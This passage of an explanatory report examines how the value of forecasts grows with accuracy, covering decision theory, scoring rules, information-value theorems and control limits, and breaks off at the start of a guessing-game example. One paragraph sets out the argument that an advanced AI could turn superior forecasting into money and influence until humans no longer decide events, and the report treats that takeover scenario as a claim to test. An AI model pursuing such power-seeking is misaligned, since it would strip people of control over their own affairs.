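# Diminishing returns to forecasting accuracy in decisions and power

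## How a forecast becomes worth something

A forecast is most useful when it gives a probability for a future event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower defaults. Forecasting accuracy is how closely these probabilities match what happens. Statisticians, economists and meteorologists have long argued over how to measure accuracy and what it is worth to people who use forecasts.

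If one actor (a firm, a state, perhaps a machine) could forecast far better than everyone else, how much more could it achieve? Returns may diminish, so that each further gain in accuracy adds less than the one before and a superb forecaster ends up only a little ahead of a good one. Or a small edge, used often enough, may grow into a large advantage. The answer depends on the decisions that the forecasts inform and, less obviously, on the unit used to measure accuracy.

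### The price of a forecast

Decision theory prices a forecast by comparing two averages. Work out the best expected payoff that the actor can get by choosing without the forecast. Then, for each forecast that might arrive, work out the best expected payoff given that forecast, and average these payoffs according to how likely each forecast is. The second figure minus the first is the value of information. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, write it with a value function V, which gives the expected payoff of the best available action under any set of beliefs:

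value of information = E[V(q)] − V(p)

Here p is the prior (the actor's probabilities before the forecast), q is the posterior (the probabilities after it), and E is the average over the possible posteriors. The value is never negative, because the actor can always ignore the forecast.

The definition requires the posteriors to average out to the prior, which in practice means that the actor gives the forecast as much weight as it deserves. Someone who takes an overconfident forecast at face value can do worse than with no forecast. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, think it fair to call such a forecast "worse than useless".

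*The Value of Information in War*, an essay on decision analysis, credits the 1966 theory of information value to Ronald Howard of Stanford. Howard's own example was a construction firm preparing a sealed bid. He asked how much the firm should pay to learn the lowest rival bid in advance from a clairvoyant who knows it. A forecast that is always right, like the clairvoyant's, is called perfect information, and no real forecast of the same event can be worth more in the same decision.

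The standard classroom example is the umbrella problem. Katz and Murphy (1987), in *Quality/Value Relationship for Imperfect Information in the Umbrella Problem*, extended it to show how a forecast's economic value changes as its quality rises. *The Value of Information in War* gives a version with a 10% chance of heavy rain and a $500 suit that the rain would ruin. Suppose also that an umbrella costs $20, lasts a day and keeps the suit dry, and that the owner cares only about average cost. The figures that follow are this report's own calculations from those assumptions.

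Going without an umbrella costs $50 a day on average (10% of $500), so with no forecast the owner buys one every day for $20. With perfect information, the owner buys one only on the 10% of days when it rains and spends an average of $2 a day. Perfect information is therefore worth $18 a day.

A forecaster who is right on 90% of rainy days and 90% of dry days calls rain on 18% of days. Half of those calls are false alarms, because dry days are so much more common. After an all-clear, the chance of rain is 1.2% and the expected loss on the suit is about $6, less than the price of an umbrella, so the owner buys an umbrella only after a forecast of rain. On average, umbrellas then cost $3.60 a day and suits lost after a mistaken all-clear cost $5 a day. The total is $8.60, which makes the forecast worth $11.40 a day.

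### When one source beats another for everybody

The price of $11.40 applies only to one person with one suit. The mathematician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is better than another for every possible user. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took his definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman: one experiment (his word for any source of data) is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it allows any result that the other allows. He connected this definition with a test that doesn't involve decisions, which is whether someone who has the first source could imitate the second by adding random noise. If so, the first source is more informative, and Blackwell also proved the converse for two possible states of the world, such as rain and no rain. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that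 the two comparisons are equivalent and removed an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* puts the result in economists' terms, saying that every Bayesian decision-maker can do at least as well with the more informative signal.

So a lone decision-maker never loses by switching to a more informative source, though the theorem does not cover rivals who change their behaviour once they learn what the actor knows. The ordering also leaves many pairs of forecasters unranked, because which one is more useful can depend on the user's options. Suppose Anna never misses a rainy day but raises a false alarm on 20% of dry ones, while Ben never raises a false alarm but misses half of the rainy days. Anna's forecasts are worth $14.40 a day to the owner of the suit. Ben's are worth nothing, because the risk of rain after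 his all-clear is still high enough to justify an umbrella. If the only protection is a $300 hired car, Anna's forecasts are worth nothing, because her alarms are too unreliable to act on, and Ben's are worth $10 a day (own calculations, with the other assumptions unchanged).

### Measuring accuracy

People need a single number for a forecaster's record, and the oldest one still in wide use comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed scoring each forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Brier added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his score ran from 0 to 2. The modern version for yes-or-no events counts the squared gap once and runs from 0 to 1. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained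 three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale), while someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21 on the modern scale).

That second forecaster, who says 30% every day when it rains on 30% of days, is still perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) uses the same kind of base-rate forecast to argue that calibration should not be the only test, since more refined predictions let people fit their decisions better to their own needs. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) splits the Brier score into a calibration score, which measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the observed frequencies, and a refinement score, which measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. A forecaster who knows nothing about the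 weather can follow a mechanical procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, so only the refinement score reflects knowledge of the weather.

The third measure counts bits, where one bit is the information gained by learning the result of a fair coin toss. Roulston and Smith score a forecast by its "ignorance", the number of bits someone with the forecast still lacks about the outcome. If the forecast gave probability f to what happened, the ignorance is −log₂ f.

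One of Foster and Hart's examples shows how calibration, Brier score, information and usefulness can differ. It rains every other day, and a forecaster says 75% on each wet day and 25% on each dry one. Calibration is poor, since every probability is 25 points off. The Brier score is 1/16, or 0.0625, and all of it is calibration error, because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly. Taken at face value, they leave 0.42 of the original one bit of uncertainty each day (own calculation). A user who has kept a record knows that "75%" means certain rain and "25%" means none, and so has no uncertainty left. For a user who takes the numbers at face value, the forecast's usefulness depends on the decision. If the user can protect a $500 suit by paying $300 for a car, the forecast leads to the right choice every day. If a $20 umbrella would protect the suit, the forecast changes nothing,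 because even a 25% risk of rain justifies buying one.

One forecaster can have a better Brier score than another but a worse score in bits. Roulston and Smith compare forecasts of 5% and 47.5% for an event with a true chance of 25%. The 5% forecast is slightly nearer the truth and has the better expected Brier score, 0.228 against 0.238, but its expected ignorance is worse, at 1.14 bits against 0.97 (own calculations from their formulas). The logarithmic penalty for a confident mistake grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome nears zero, whereas the Brier penalty for a single forecast never exceeds 1.

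They attribute the difference to the users each score represents. For each user facing a choice like the umbrella one, the relevant ratio is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. If these ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Brier score is equivalent to the average result across users. The Ignorance score corresponds to a population with more people near the two ends, where protection is either very cheap or costs nearly as much as the loss. The suit owner, with a ratio of 0.04, is near the low end.

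Brier reported the complaint that the best forecasts by any agreed score "may not be the most useful forecasts". In a 1993 paper, Murphy distinguished a forecast's quality, or how well it matches observations, from its value to the people who use it. He noted that the relation between the two is nonlinear, and that value may even fall as quality rises if quality is reduced to a single dimension. The umbrella example shows how much the choice of unit matters even when value never falls. The table gives this report's calculations for four forecasters, each as reliable on wet days as on dry ones, who state correct probabilities after each call.

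| Share of days called correctly | Brier score | Bits gained per day | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.084 | 0.04 | $0 |
| 80% | 0.075 | 0.10 | $4.80 |
| 90% | 0.055 | 0.21 | $11.40 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.47 | $18.00 |

The 70% forecaster is worthless here because the owner buys an umbrella whatever the forecast. From 80% up to 100%, each extra percentage point of correct calls is worth the same 66 cents. Measured in bits, the same improvement has diminishing returns, worth about $62 per bit between 80% and 90% and about $26 per bit between 90% and 100%. The Brier score also gives diminishing returns over that range, so a claim that returns to accuracy diminish needs to specify the unit of accuracy.

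### What holds value down, and what multiplies it

The suit owner can only buy or not buy. A 50% chance of rain and a 95% chance lead to the same purchase, so the extra precision makes no difference. Many larger decisions also involve only a few distinct actions, each of which fits a wide range of forecasts.

Even perfect information saves the owner only $18 of the $20 a day, because knowing about rain does not stop it. If no umbrella were for sale, a perfect forecast would be worth nothing. *Predictability past predictability present* makes the general point that the value of a weather forecast depends on the ability to take some mitigating action as well as on the information in it. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) proves a related theorem that taking options away from a decision-maker cannot make information more valuable across the board, except in special cases that involve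 actions nobody would ever choose.

A forecast's worth also depends on the actor's capacity, the fixed amount of money, staff or equipment it can commit. A council with ten gritting lorries may learn exactly which two hundred roads will freeze tonight, but it can still treat only as many as ten lorries can reach.

Breadth, the number of independent decisions to which a forecaster's skill applies, increases the value of that skill. For one decision a day, the 90% forecaster is a minor convenience worth $11.40. Across a million independent decisions of the same kind, the same skill is worth $11.4 million a day, and good and bad luck largely cancel out. Luck may not cancel out if the decisions aren't independent, as when a million commuters in one city all get wet in the same storm.

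An edge compounds when the gains from one decision increase the stake in the next. Roulston and Smith, drawing on earlier work by the information theorist John Kelly, show that bits are the natural unit for such an edge. Suppose a gambler divides all their wealth among the outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities, and the house sets its odds from its own forecast. The gambler's long-run growth rate, in doublings per bet, equals the house's expected ignorance minus the gambler's. In the example with a true chance of 25%, a gambler who believes 47.5%, facing a house that believes 5%, has an edge of 0.17 bits and doubles their money about every six bets (own calculation), for as long as the house keeps accepting bets at those odds. The gambler's forecast is bad, but they make money because the house's is worse when measured in bits.

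The most ambitious claim about forecasting is that an advanced AI could use it to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over all opponents combined. On this view, a system that predicted markets, politics and its rivals' plans far better than any person or institution could would win most contests that depend on foresight. It would turn the winnings into money and influence and use those to win larger contests, until its advantage was decisive and humans no longer decided what happens on Earth. The argument holds only if better predictions change what the system does, and those actions give it more control over events than its opponents have together.

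## Theorems on choices among a few actions

Economists have proved theorems about how a forecast's value grows with its accuracy when one decision-maker chooses among a few actions and the forecast is free. In several of these theorems, returns increase over part of the range of accuracy. Much of the apparent disagreement between the theorems comes from measuring accuracy in different units.

### The value function and its bends

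De Lara and Gossner illustrate their value function V (the best expected payoff at each belief) with a small payoff table with two states of the world. Their numbers could describe a farmer who must plant before knowing whether the season will be dry or wet.

| Action | Payoff if dry | Payoff if wet |
|---|---|---|
| Plant millet | 3 | 0 |
| Plant a mixture | 2 | 2 |
| Plant rice | 0 | 2.5 |

(Their table also has a fourth action that pays nothing in either state, which the farmer never takes.) If p is the chance of a wet season, millet has an expected payoff of 3(1 − p), the mixture always pays 2, and rice has an expected payoff of 2.5p. The value function is whichever of these is largest:

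V(p) = max{3(1 − p), 2, 2.5p}

Millet is best when the chance of a wet season is below 1/3, the mixture is best between 1/3 and 4/5, and rice is best above 4/5. On a graph, each action is a straight line and V is the upper edge of the three lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards, which is what it means for V to be convex.

A forecast has value only if the probabilities it might lead to lie on either side of a bend in the curve. A farmer who starts at even odds plants the mixture and gets 2. If a forecast moves the chance of a wet season to either 40% or 60%, the farmer still plants the mixture and gets 2. If it moves the chance to either 10% or 90%, the farmer plants millet at 10% and expects 2.7, or plants rice at 90% and expects 2.25. These average 2.475, so the forecast is worth 0.475. On the graph, this value is the height above the curve, at the prior,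 of a straight line between the two points that the forecast might lead to. The height is zero if the curve is straight between those points.

### Confident, undecided and flexible

De Lara and Gossner sort decision-makers by what the value function looks like around their prior.

A decision-maker is confident if one action is clearly best and stays best under small changes of belief, as is true of the farmer at even odds. De Lara and Gossner define the confidence set as all the beliefs at which whatever was best under the prior is still best. For this farmer, it runs from 1/3 to 4/5. They prove that a forecast has positive value if and only if it has some chance of moving the belief outside this set, and that this value is at most a constant times the posterior's average distance from the set. A forecast that never leads the farmer to give up the mixture is therefore worth nothing, like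 the 70% rain forecaster to the owner of the suit.

An undecided decision-maker is indifferent between two or more actions. For example, a farmer who puts the chance of a wet season at 1/3 expects a payoff of 2 from either millet or the mixture. Even weak evidence is useful here because it breaks the tie, and its value grows in proportion to how far it moves the farmer's belief. A forecast that moves the chance up or down by 5 percentage points is worth 0.075, and one that moves it by 10 points is worth 0.15 (own calculations).

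When a decision-maker can adjust the action by degrees and the best action shifts smoothly with the belief, the value of evidence grows with the square of how far it moves the belief. A small change in belief calls for a small change in action, and an action slightly off the best one loses very little because the payoff is nearly flat around its peak. For example, someone whose pay is docked by their Brier score chooses what probability to state, and can state any number. Starting from 50%, evidence that moves them 10 points either way reduces their expected penalty by 0.01, and evidence that moves them 20 points reduces it by 0.04 (own calculations).

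The same person can be in any of the three conditions, depending on the probability of loss. In De Lara and Gossner's insurance example, the owner of a valuable object can buy any amount of cover for a fixed fee plus a rate per unit. Below some probability of loss, the owner buys none. At that threshold, the owner is indifferent between buying none and buying a substantial amount, and above it the owner buys cover that increases with the risk. News that shifts the probability of loss up or down by a small amount ε is worth nothing to the owner below the threshold, an amount proportional to ε at the threshold, and an amount proportional to ε² above it.

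### One farmer, several units

The table shows the value of a forecast over the whole range of accuracy, measured by the forecaster's hit rate (the share of seasons called correctly). The farmer again faces even odds, and the forecaster is equally reliable in dry and wet years. All the figures are this report's own calculations from De Lara and Gossner's payoffs, and the last two columns give the average gain since the row above.

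| Hit rate | Bits per forecast | Value | Gain per percentage point | Gain per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 66.7% | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 1.35 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.475 | 0.0275 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.0275 | 0.59 |

Returns never diminish when accuracy is measured by hit rate. The first 16.7 points are worth nothing because the farmer plants the mixture whatever the forecast. Above a hit rate of 2/3, the farmer switches to millet when the forecast is for a dry season. Above 80%, the farmer also switches to rice when the forecast is for a wet season, and each extra point is worth almost twice as much as before because both forecasts now change the planting.

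The marginal value per bit follows a sawtooth pattern. It is zero until the hit rate reaches 2/3, where it jumps to 1.5. It then falls to 0.75, jumps to about 1.4 when rice comes into use at 80%, and falls towards zero as the forecaster nears perfection. The value per bit is so low near the end because the final percentage points require so much information. Going from 99% to 100% takes 0.08 bits, about as much as going from 50% to 66.7%.

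The Brier score gives a milder sawtooth. The value of a 0.01 improvement in the score starts at zero, peaks twice at about 0.045, and is 0.0275 just short of a perfect score.

The flexible case has no jumps, but whether returns to accuracy are increasing, constant or diminishing still depends on the unit. Suppose the person whose pay depends on their Brier score starts at 50% and receives the same symmetric signals. Each extra percentage point in the signal's hit rate is worth more than the last, while each 0.01 off the Brier score is worth the same by construction. Each extra bit is worth less than the last, with the value falling from 0.35 per bit at the start towards zero (own calculations).

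### When a little information is worth nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a theorem suggesting that the value of information normally rises slowly at first. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates and extends it. Let θ be the amount of information, with θ = 0 for an uninformative source. The original theorem has finitely many states and possible signals, and makes two assumptions. The probability of each signal in each state changes smoothly as θ rises from zero. The decision-maker's best response to each signal also changes continuously, starting from the same action a₀ for every signal at θ = 0. Under these assumptions, the marginal value of information at θ = 0 is zero.

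The reason is that a tiny increase in θ can help in only two ways. It allows the decision-maker to adjust the response to each signal, but a₀ was already the best action, so a small adjustment gains nothing to first order. It also changes how often each signal appears in each state, which makes no difference while all the signals lead to a₀. Write μ(s) for the prior probability of state s, u(a₀, s) for the payoff of a₀ in that state, and q′(y | s) for the rate at which the probability of signal y changes with θ. Then the marginal value at zero is

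Σₛ μ(s) · u(a₀, s) · [Σ_y q′(y | s)] = 0

The sum in square brackets is zero because the probabilities of all the signals must always add up to 1.

Free information never harms a lone decision-maker. So if its marginal value starts at zero, the source is either useless at every level or has increasing returns somewhere. Radner and Stiglitz concluded that people do not buy small quantities of information, that demand for it jumps as its price changes, and that people tend to specialise in producing it. The farmer's demand jumps in this way. If symmetric forecasts cost a fixed price per bit, the farmer buys nothing above a price of about 0.895 and about half a bit just below it, which corresponds to a forecaster with a hit rate of 89% (own calculation).

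Chade and Schlee agree that there may be no natural unit for the amount of information, but they show that rescaling θ does not solve the problem of the slow start once information has a cost. If the first unit costs something and brings in nothing, the buyer's net gain falls below zero before it rises. Rescaling moves this dip but cannot remove it. A small purchase therefore loses money whatever the unit, even though the unit affects whether returns are described as "diminishing".

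#### Where the theorem fails

The theorem's assumptions are stronger than they look, and Chade and Schlee give a counterexample for each. In one, a person choosing a stake between 0 and 1 on a fair bet at even odds is indifferent among all the stakes, so even the faintest hint moves them to 0 or 1 and has positive value from the start.

Conclusive clues are another exception. Such a clue can appear in only one of the two states, with a probability that increases with θ. When θ is tiny the clue hardly ever appears, but when it does, it reveals the state, so even a little of this kind of information is worth having. De Lara and Gossner get a similar result by comparing evidence that arrives as a continuous, noisy signal with evidence that arrives as occasional distinct events. For a confident decision-maker, the first moments of observation have no marginal value when the evidence is continuous,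 but they do have some when it arrives as events, provided that a single event would be enough to reverse the decision.

How the evidence is modeled can matter as much as the decision. Chade and Schlee compare a signal equal to θ times the truth plus noise with one equal to √θ times the truth plus noise. The theorem applies to the first but need not apply to the second, because the slope of √θ is infinite at zero. The second signal is equivalent to averaging θ separate noisy observations. Chade and Schlee find it reasonable for a consumer learning about a product but less so for a firm learning about demand.

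*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that involves only the information. In that paper's terms, I think these exceptions depend on how fast beliefs start to change.

If the average movement of beliefs shrinks faster than θ as θ approaches zero, the marginal value of information at zero is zero for every set of payoffs. Otherwise, it is positive for some set of payoffs.

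These results do not amount to a general theorem in the other direction. Chade and Schlee explain why it is so hard to guarantee diminishing returns for every decision. Better forecasts usually produce more extreme beliefs than worse forecasts ever reach. Someone's decision can then have its switching point among those extremes, and all the earlier improvement is worth nothing to that person. For example, no forecaster with a hit rate below 80% can get the farmer to switch to rice.

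These results apply to a decision-maker acting alone. Amir and Lazzati (2016) extend the analysis to games in which one player's higher action encourages the others to choose higher actions too. They derive conditions under which returns to information increase over the whole range, so that each player acquires either as much information as possible or none.

### Counting observations

In *The Demand for Information*, Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005) measure information by sample size, perhaps the most natural unit for anyone who has to pay for evidence. They find that the marginal value of information starts at zero, rises, peaks and then falls exponentially. The 2008 version of the paper specifies two states, two actions and normally distributed noise, and describes the results as approximately true when information is measured by the number of weak, discrete signals.

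An example shows where the hump comes from. An assayer earns $100 for correctly naming which of two seams a load of ore came from. The first seam produces 80% of loads. Each reading is noisy, and the two seams' average readings differ by half a standard deviation. With no readings, the assayer always names the first seam and earns $80 on average. Perfect information would raise this to $100, so it is worth $20. These figures are this report's own calculations.

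| Readings taken | Value so far | Average value of each reading since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| 4 | $1.38 | $0.46 |
| 8 | $4.19 | $0.70 |
| 16 | $8.79 | $0.58 |
| 32 | $14.17 | $0.34 |
| 64 | $18.26 | $0.13 |
| 100 | $19.52 | $0.04 |

One reading almost never outweighs the assayer's initial confidence in the first seam, so it almost never changes the answer. After a few readings, the evidence is often strong enough to rival that confidence, and one more reading has a fair chance of changing the answer. After about sixty, the answer is nearly always clear. Another reading matters only if the evidence so far leaves the choice nearly tied, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

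The slow start depends on the assayer initially favouring one seam. If the two seams are equally common, the assayer begins undecided, and the first reading is worth $9.87 and the next three about $3.09 each, so returns diminish from the start (own calculations). De Lara and Gossner find the same contrast for evidence that arrives continuously, whose marginal value at the start is zero for a confident decision-maker and infinite for an undecided one.

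Keppo and colleagues also calculate what this means for buyers' demand for information, which is highest among those who are most uncertain. As the price rises, demand suddenly drops to zero, and the smallest purchase worth making costs, on average, more than 2.5% of what is at stake.

The exponential decline at the far end is more general than the hump. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, prove that the decline occurs for any finite number of states and actions. They also find that, once the sample is large, an extra signal is worth more when the signals are poor, presumably because poor signals leave more doubt.

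But extra readings can be worth less and less even when each extra point of accuracy is worth the same. The assayer earns $1 for every extra percentage point of loads named correctly, whether accuracy is 81% or 99%. Returns to readings diminish because each reading eventually adds fewer correct answers. A forecaster who found an easier way to reach 99% would still gain the same amount from each percentage point.

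The decline depends on limited stakes. With finitely many states and actions, the payoff has an upper limit, so the gains from more evidence must eventually shrink. Chade and Schlee construct a decision whose payoff has no upper limit. The payoff is 2a − sa², where s is either 0 or 1 and the action a can be any positive number. If s is 0, a larger action is always better, so the decision-maker chooses a larger a as they become more confident that s is 0. The value of evidence then grows exponentially with the sample size, and each observation is worth more than the one before. Few people can commit without limit, but the example shows that the growth stops in other decisions because the stakes are limited, not because of any property of information.

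### Information chosen for the decision

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the slow start comes from fixing the kind of information in advance. The farmer's forecaster improved equally at predicting dry and wet years, and a small improvement of that kind was useless. Suppose instead that the farmer could choose any forecast that carries the same few bits of information.

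A good choice would be an alarm that sounds in 5% of years and, when it does, raises the chance of a dry season from 50% to 81%. The farmer then plants millet and has an expected payoff of 2.43 instead of 2. Averaged over all years, the alarm is worth 0.0215, although it carries only 0.016 bits of information. A symmetric forecaster with the same number of bits has a hit rate of 57% and is worth nothing to the farmer (own calculations).

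Whitmeyer measures the amount of information by how far, on average, the posterior diverges from the prior. Several measures of divergence qualify, including the reduction in uncertainty in bits. He assumes that the decision-maker gets the most useful source available for each amount of information. Value is then concave in the amount, so each extra unit is worth no more than the last, and the first unit always has positive value.

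In the proof, the decision maker tosses a coin to choose between the best source for a small budget and the best source for a large one. This uses the average of the two budgets and yields the average of the two values. The best source for that average budget must do at least as well, so returns never increase as the budget grows. They diminish strictly if only two actions are worth considering, but with three they may stay constant over a range of budgets.

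The result reverses if the source is the least useful one that contains a given amount of information. An adversary could use the first bits to move the farmer's belief around between 1/3 and 4/5, where the best action stays the same. Whitmeyer shows that with finitely many actions, value is then "almost never concave", meaning that arbitrarily close to any prior there is another at which the first bits have no value.

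An analyst who knows which decision the client faces, and roughly where the client would switch actions, can come close to the efficient case by researching whatever might move the client past that point. A forecaster who gets slightly better at everything isn't targeting any particular decision, and an alarm designed for this farmer may do little for a neighbour with a different prior. Whitmeyer's theorem therefore gives good support to the claim that well-directed research has diminishing returns, but less support to the same claim about general forecasting skill.

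### A longer menu of actions

Whether a longer menu of actions removes the dead zones depends on which actions are added. Whitmeyer shows this in *Making Information More Valuable* with the example of a doctor treating an injured hand. The hand may have a sprain, a simple fracture or a displaced fracture, and the doctor can do nothing or put on a cast. When a sprain and a break are equally likely, the doctor is undecided and any information helps.

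Adding surgery, which is the best choice only if the doctor is confident that the fracture is displaced, makes information at least as valuable as before. Rehabilitation exercises are a moderate option, better than doing nothing for a fracture but worse than rest for a sprain. If they are added instead of surgery, they become the best choice at intermediate beliefs, where the doctor used to be torn. Information that moves those beliefs only a little then becomes worthless.

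Whitmeyer calls an action like surgery "refining" because it replaces the same existing action at every belief where it is the best choice. He proves that adding a single action makes every possible forecast at least as valuable as before, at every prior, if and only if the new action is refining.

The farmer's mixture has the same role as the exercises. Without it, a farmer at even odds would plant millet and expect 1.5. A forecaster with a 70% hit rate would then be worth 0.425, compared with 0.05 when the mixture is available, and a perfect forecaster would be worth 1.25, compared with 0.75. The farmer is still no better off without the mixture. Total expected payoff with the 70% forecaster is 1.925 without it and 2.05 with it, and the two totals are equal at hit rates of 80% or higher (own calculations). A good hedge provides some of the benefit of a forecaster, so people who have already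 hedged have less to gain from better forecasts.

Whitmeyer proves that adding actions cannot reduce the value of any forecast at a given prior if the same action is best at that prior with and without the additions. For example, if the person whose pay depends on their Brier score starts from 50% and may state only 0%, 50% or 100%, a symmetric signal is worthless to them until its hit rate passes 75%. If they may state any number, a signal with a 60% hit rate is already worth 0.01. At 80%, the signal is worth 0.09 with the long menu and 0.05 with the short one, but a perfect signal is worth 0.25 with either (own calculations). The longer menu therefore adds the most value to middling forecasts.

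### Finding out which case applies

Many separate decisions can together behave like one flexible decision, even if each offers only a few options. Suppose many farmers have the same three options, and their priors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecast that moves beliefs by 5 points helps only the few who are close to a switching point, and is worth 0.007 per farmer on average. A forecast that moves beliefs by 10 points helps twice as many farmers twice as much, so it is worth 0.0275, about four times as much (own calculations). Averaged over the group, value rises with the square of the movement, and so in proportion to the improvement in the Brier score, and even the smallest improvement has some value. An organisation that makes thousands of varied decisions should therefore expect some benefit from every small gain in accuracy, while one facing a single large decision may get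 none.

The theorems cannot establish which of these situations a real decision-maker is in. That depends on the decision-maker's prior, the payoff of each action in each state, and how the forecasts would change beliefs, all of which are usually unknown or disputed. The constants in De Lara and Gossner's bounds depend on the payoffs of every available action, including those nobody is currently considering. Chade and Schlee acknowledge that "we know precious little about how to choose functional forms" for the production of information, though the choice between θ and √θ can determine whether the first observation has any value.

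## Models of weak control and fixed capacity

Simple models show how much weak control and fixed capacity limit the value of accuracy. They also allow comparisons that the theorems on free information do not cover, such as between paying for a better forecast and paying for a better remedy.

### Partial protection

The cost–loss model generalizes the umbrella problem. An event has probability p and causes a loss L. Protection costs C and avoids a share c of the loss, so c measures controllability. In the umbrella problem, c was 1 because the umbrella kept the suit completely dry. Protection is worthwhile when p is greater than C/(cL).

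Suppose p is below that threshold. Without a forecast, the decision-maker does nothing and loses pL on average. With perfect warning, they protect only when the event is coming, and each time they spend C to save cL. Therefore

value of perfect warning = p(cL − C)

if cL is greater than C, and zero otherwise, because protection would then cost more than it could save.

If p is above the threshold, a decision-maker without a forecast protects every time. Perfect warning then saves only the cost of protecting when nothing happens, which averages (1 − p)C. The umbrella owner's $18 came from this formula. The formula doesn't include controllability, so making the protection more effective no longer makes the warning more valuable.

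A hypothetical riverside warehouse has a 20% chance of a flood each spring. A flood would ruin $1 million of stock. A removal crew charges $100,000 to move stock to higher ground, and the share it saves depends on how much it can move in time. The table gives the yearly value of three forecasters, each as accurate in flood years as in dry ones (own calculations).

| Share of loss avoided | 80% hit rate | 90% hit rate | Perfect |
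|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20% | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 30% | $16,000 | $28,000 | $40,000 |
| 50% | $48,000 | $64,000 | $80,000 |
| 75% | $38,000 | $59,000 | $80,000 |
| 100% | $28,000 | $54,000 | $80,000 |

At 50% protection, an owner with no forecast would be undecided, in De Lara and Gossner's sense, about whether to hire the crew. Above 50%, the owner hires it every year, and a perfect forecast only avoids removals in years without a flood. The imperfect forecasters become less valuable as protection improves further, because hiring the crew every year is already a good policy and a missed flood destroys stock that the policy would have saved.

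Between hit rates of 80% and 100%, better control makes each percentage point of accuracy worth more. If the crew can save only 20% of the stock, a forecaster is worthless up to a hit rate of 80%, and each further point is worth $1,000. If the crew can save everything, each point between 80% and 100% is worth $2,600. Returns to the hit rate are constant over that range in every row where the forecaster has any value.

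An owner with weak protection, though, gains far more from better protection than from better forecasts. With an 80% forecaster and a crew that saves 30% of the stock, the warehouse costs its owner $184,000 a year on average. Perfect forecasts would reduce this to $160,000. A crew that saved all the stock would reduce it to $72,000 with the same forecaster, and to $100,000 with no forecaster (own calculations).

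Controllability often depends on how early the warning comes. Suppose an early forecast with an 80% hit rate gives the crew time to save half the stock, while a perfect forecast arrives so late that the crew can save only 30%. The early forecast is worth $48,000 and the perfect one $40,000.

### A limit on informed control

The warehouse owner has a single remedy, but Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* derives a limit that holds for any set of actions. They measure control by entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty about a system's state. A thermostat that works well leaves little uncertainty about the temperature of a room. They treat the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for good control, although low entropy isn't enough, since a room can be reliably too cold.

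Write X for the state of the system before the action, X′ for its state afterwards and A for the action. The bound is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; A)

where H is entropy. B is the largest reduction that a blind action, chosen without any information about the state, could achieve from any starting distribution. I(X; A) is the number of bits that the action and the initial state share, or how much someone would learn about the state by seeing which action the controller took. Touchette and Lloyd conclude that each bit gathered can reduce entropy by at most one bit more than blind control could.

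Their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a proof that shows where the two terms come from. The first step is to group the cases by the action taken. Within a group, the controller always takes the same action, as a blind controller would, so it cannot reduce that group's entropy by more than B. The only other reduction comes from the grouping, because the states that prompt a given action have, on average, exactly I(X; A) less entropy than all the states together.

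One of their examples is a system with two states, like a switch that is on or off. The controller can leave the switch alone or flip it. If on and off are equally likely, neither action reduces the uncertainty when the controller can't see the switch. A controller that can see it gains one bit of information and flips the switch only when it is on, so the switch always ends up off and one bit of entropy is removed. A controller whose sensor is right 90% of the time gains 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

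A bit of information can give less than a bit of control. Suppose the switch is now on only 10% of the time. The same sensor provides 0.21 bits, like the 90% rain forecaster, but the controller cannot use them to reduce entropy. After a reading of "on", the switch is as likely to be off as on, so flipping it doesn't help (own calculation from Touchette and Lloyd's formula).

How much information the controller needs also depends on the actions available to it. If it had a third action that forced the switch off whatever its state, it could remove all the uncertainty without measuring the switch's state. In a chaotic system, by contrast, small differences keep growing, and every available action may increase uncertainty. If the range of possible positions doubles at each step, the controller needs at least one bit of information per step to stop its uncertainty from growing. With less, its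 uncertainty still grows, but more slowly than it would with no information.

The theorem covers one observation followed by one action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version "very weak". That version adds up the bits shared at each step but leaves out what the controller remembers from earlier measurements. It also guarantees only that some strategy stays within the total. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the original analysis from entropy to more general convex cost functions.

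### A guessing game

A single observed bit can add more than one bit of control without violating the bound, as a game with five-digit binary strings shows. A computer picks one of the 32 strings at random, and the player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible.

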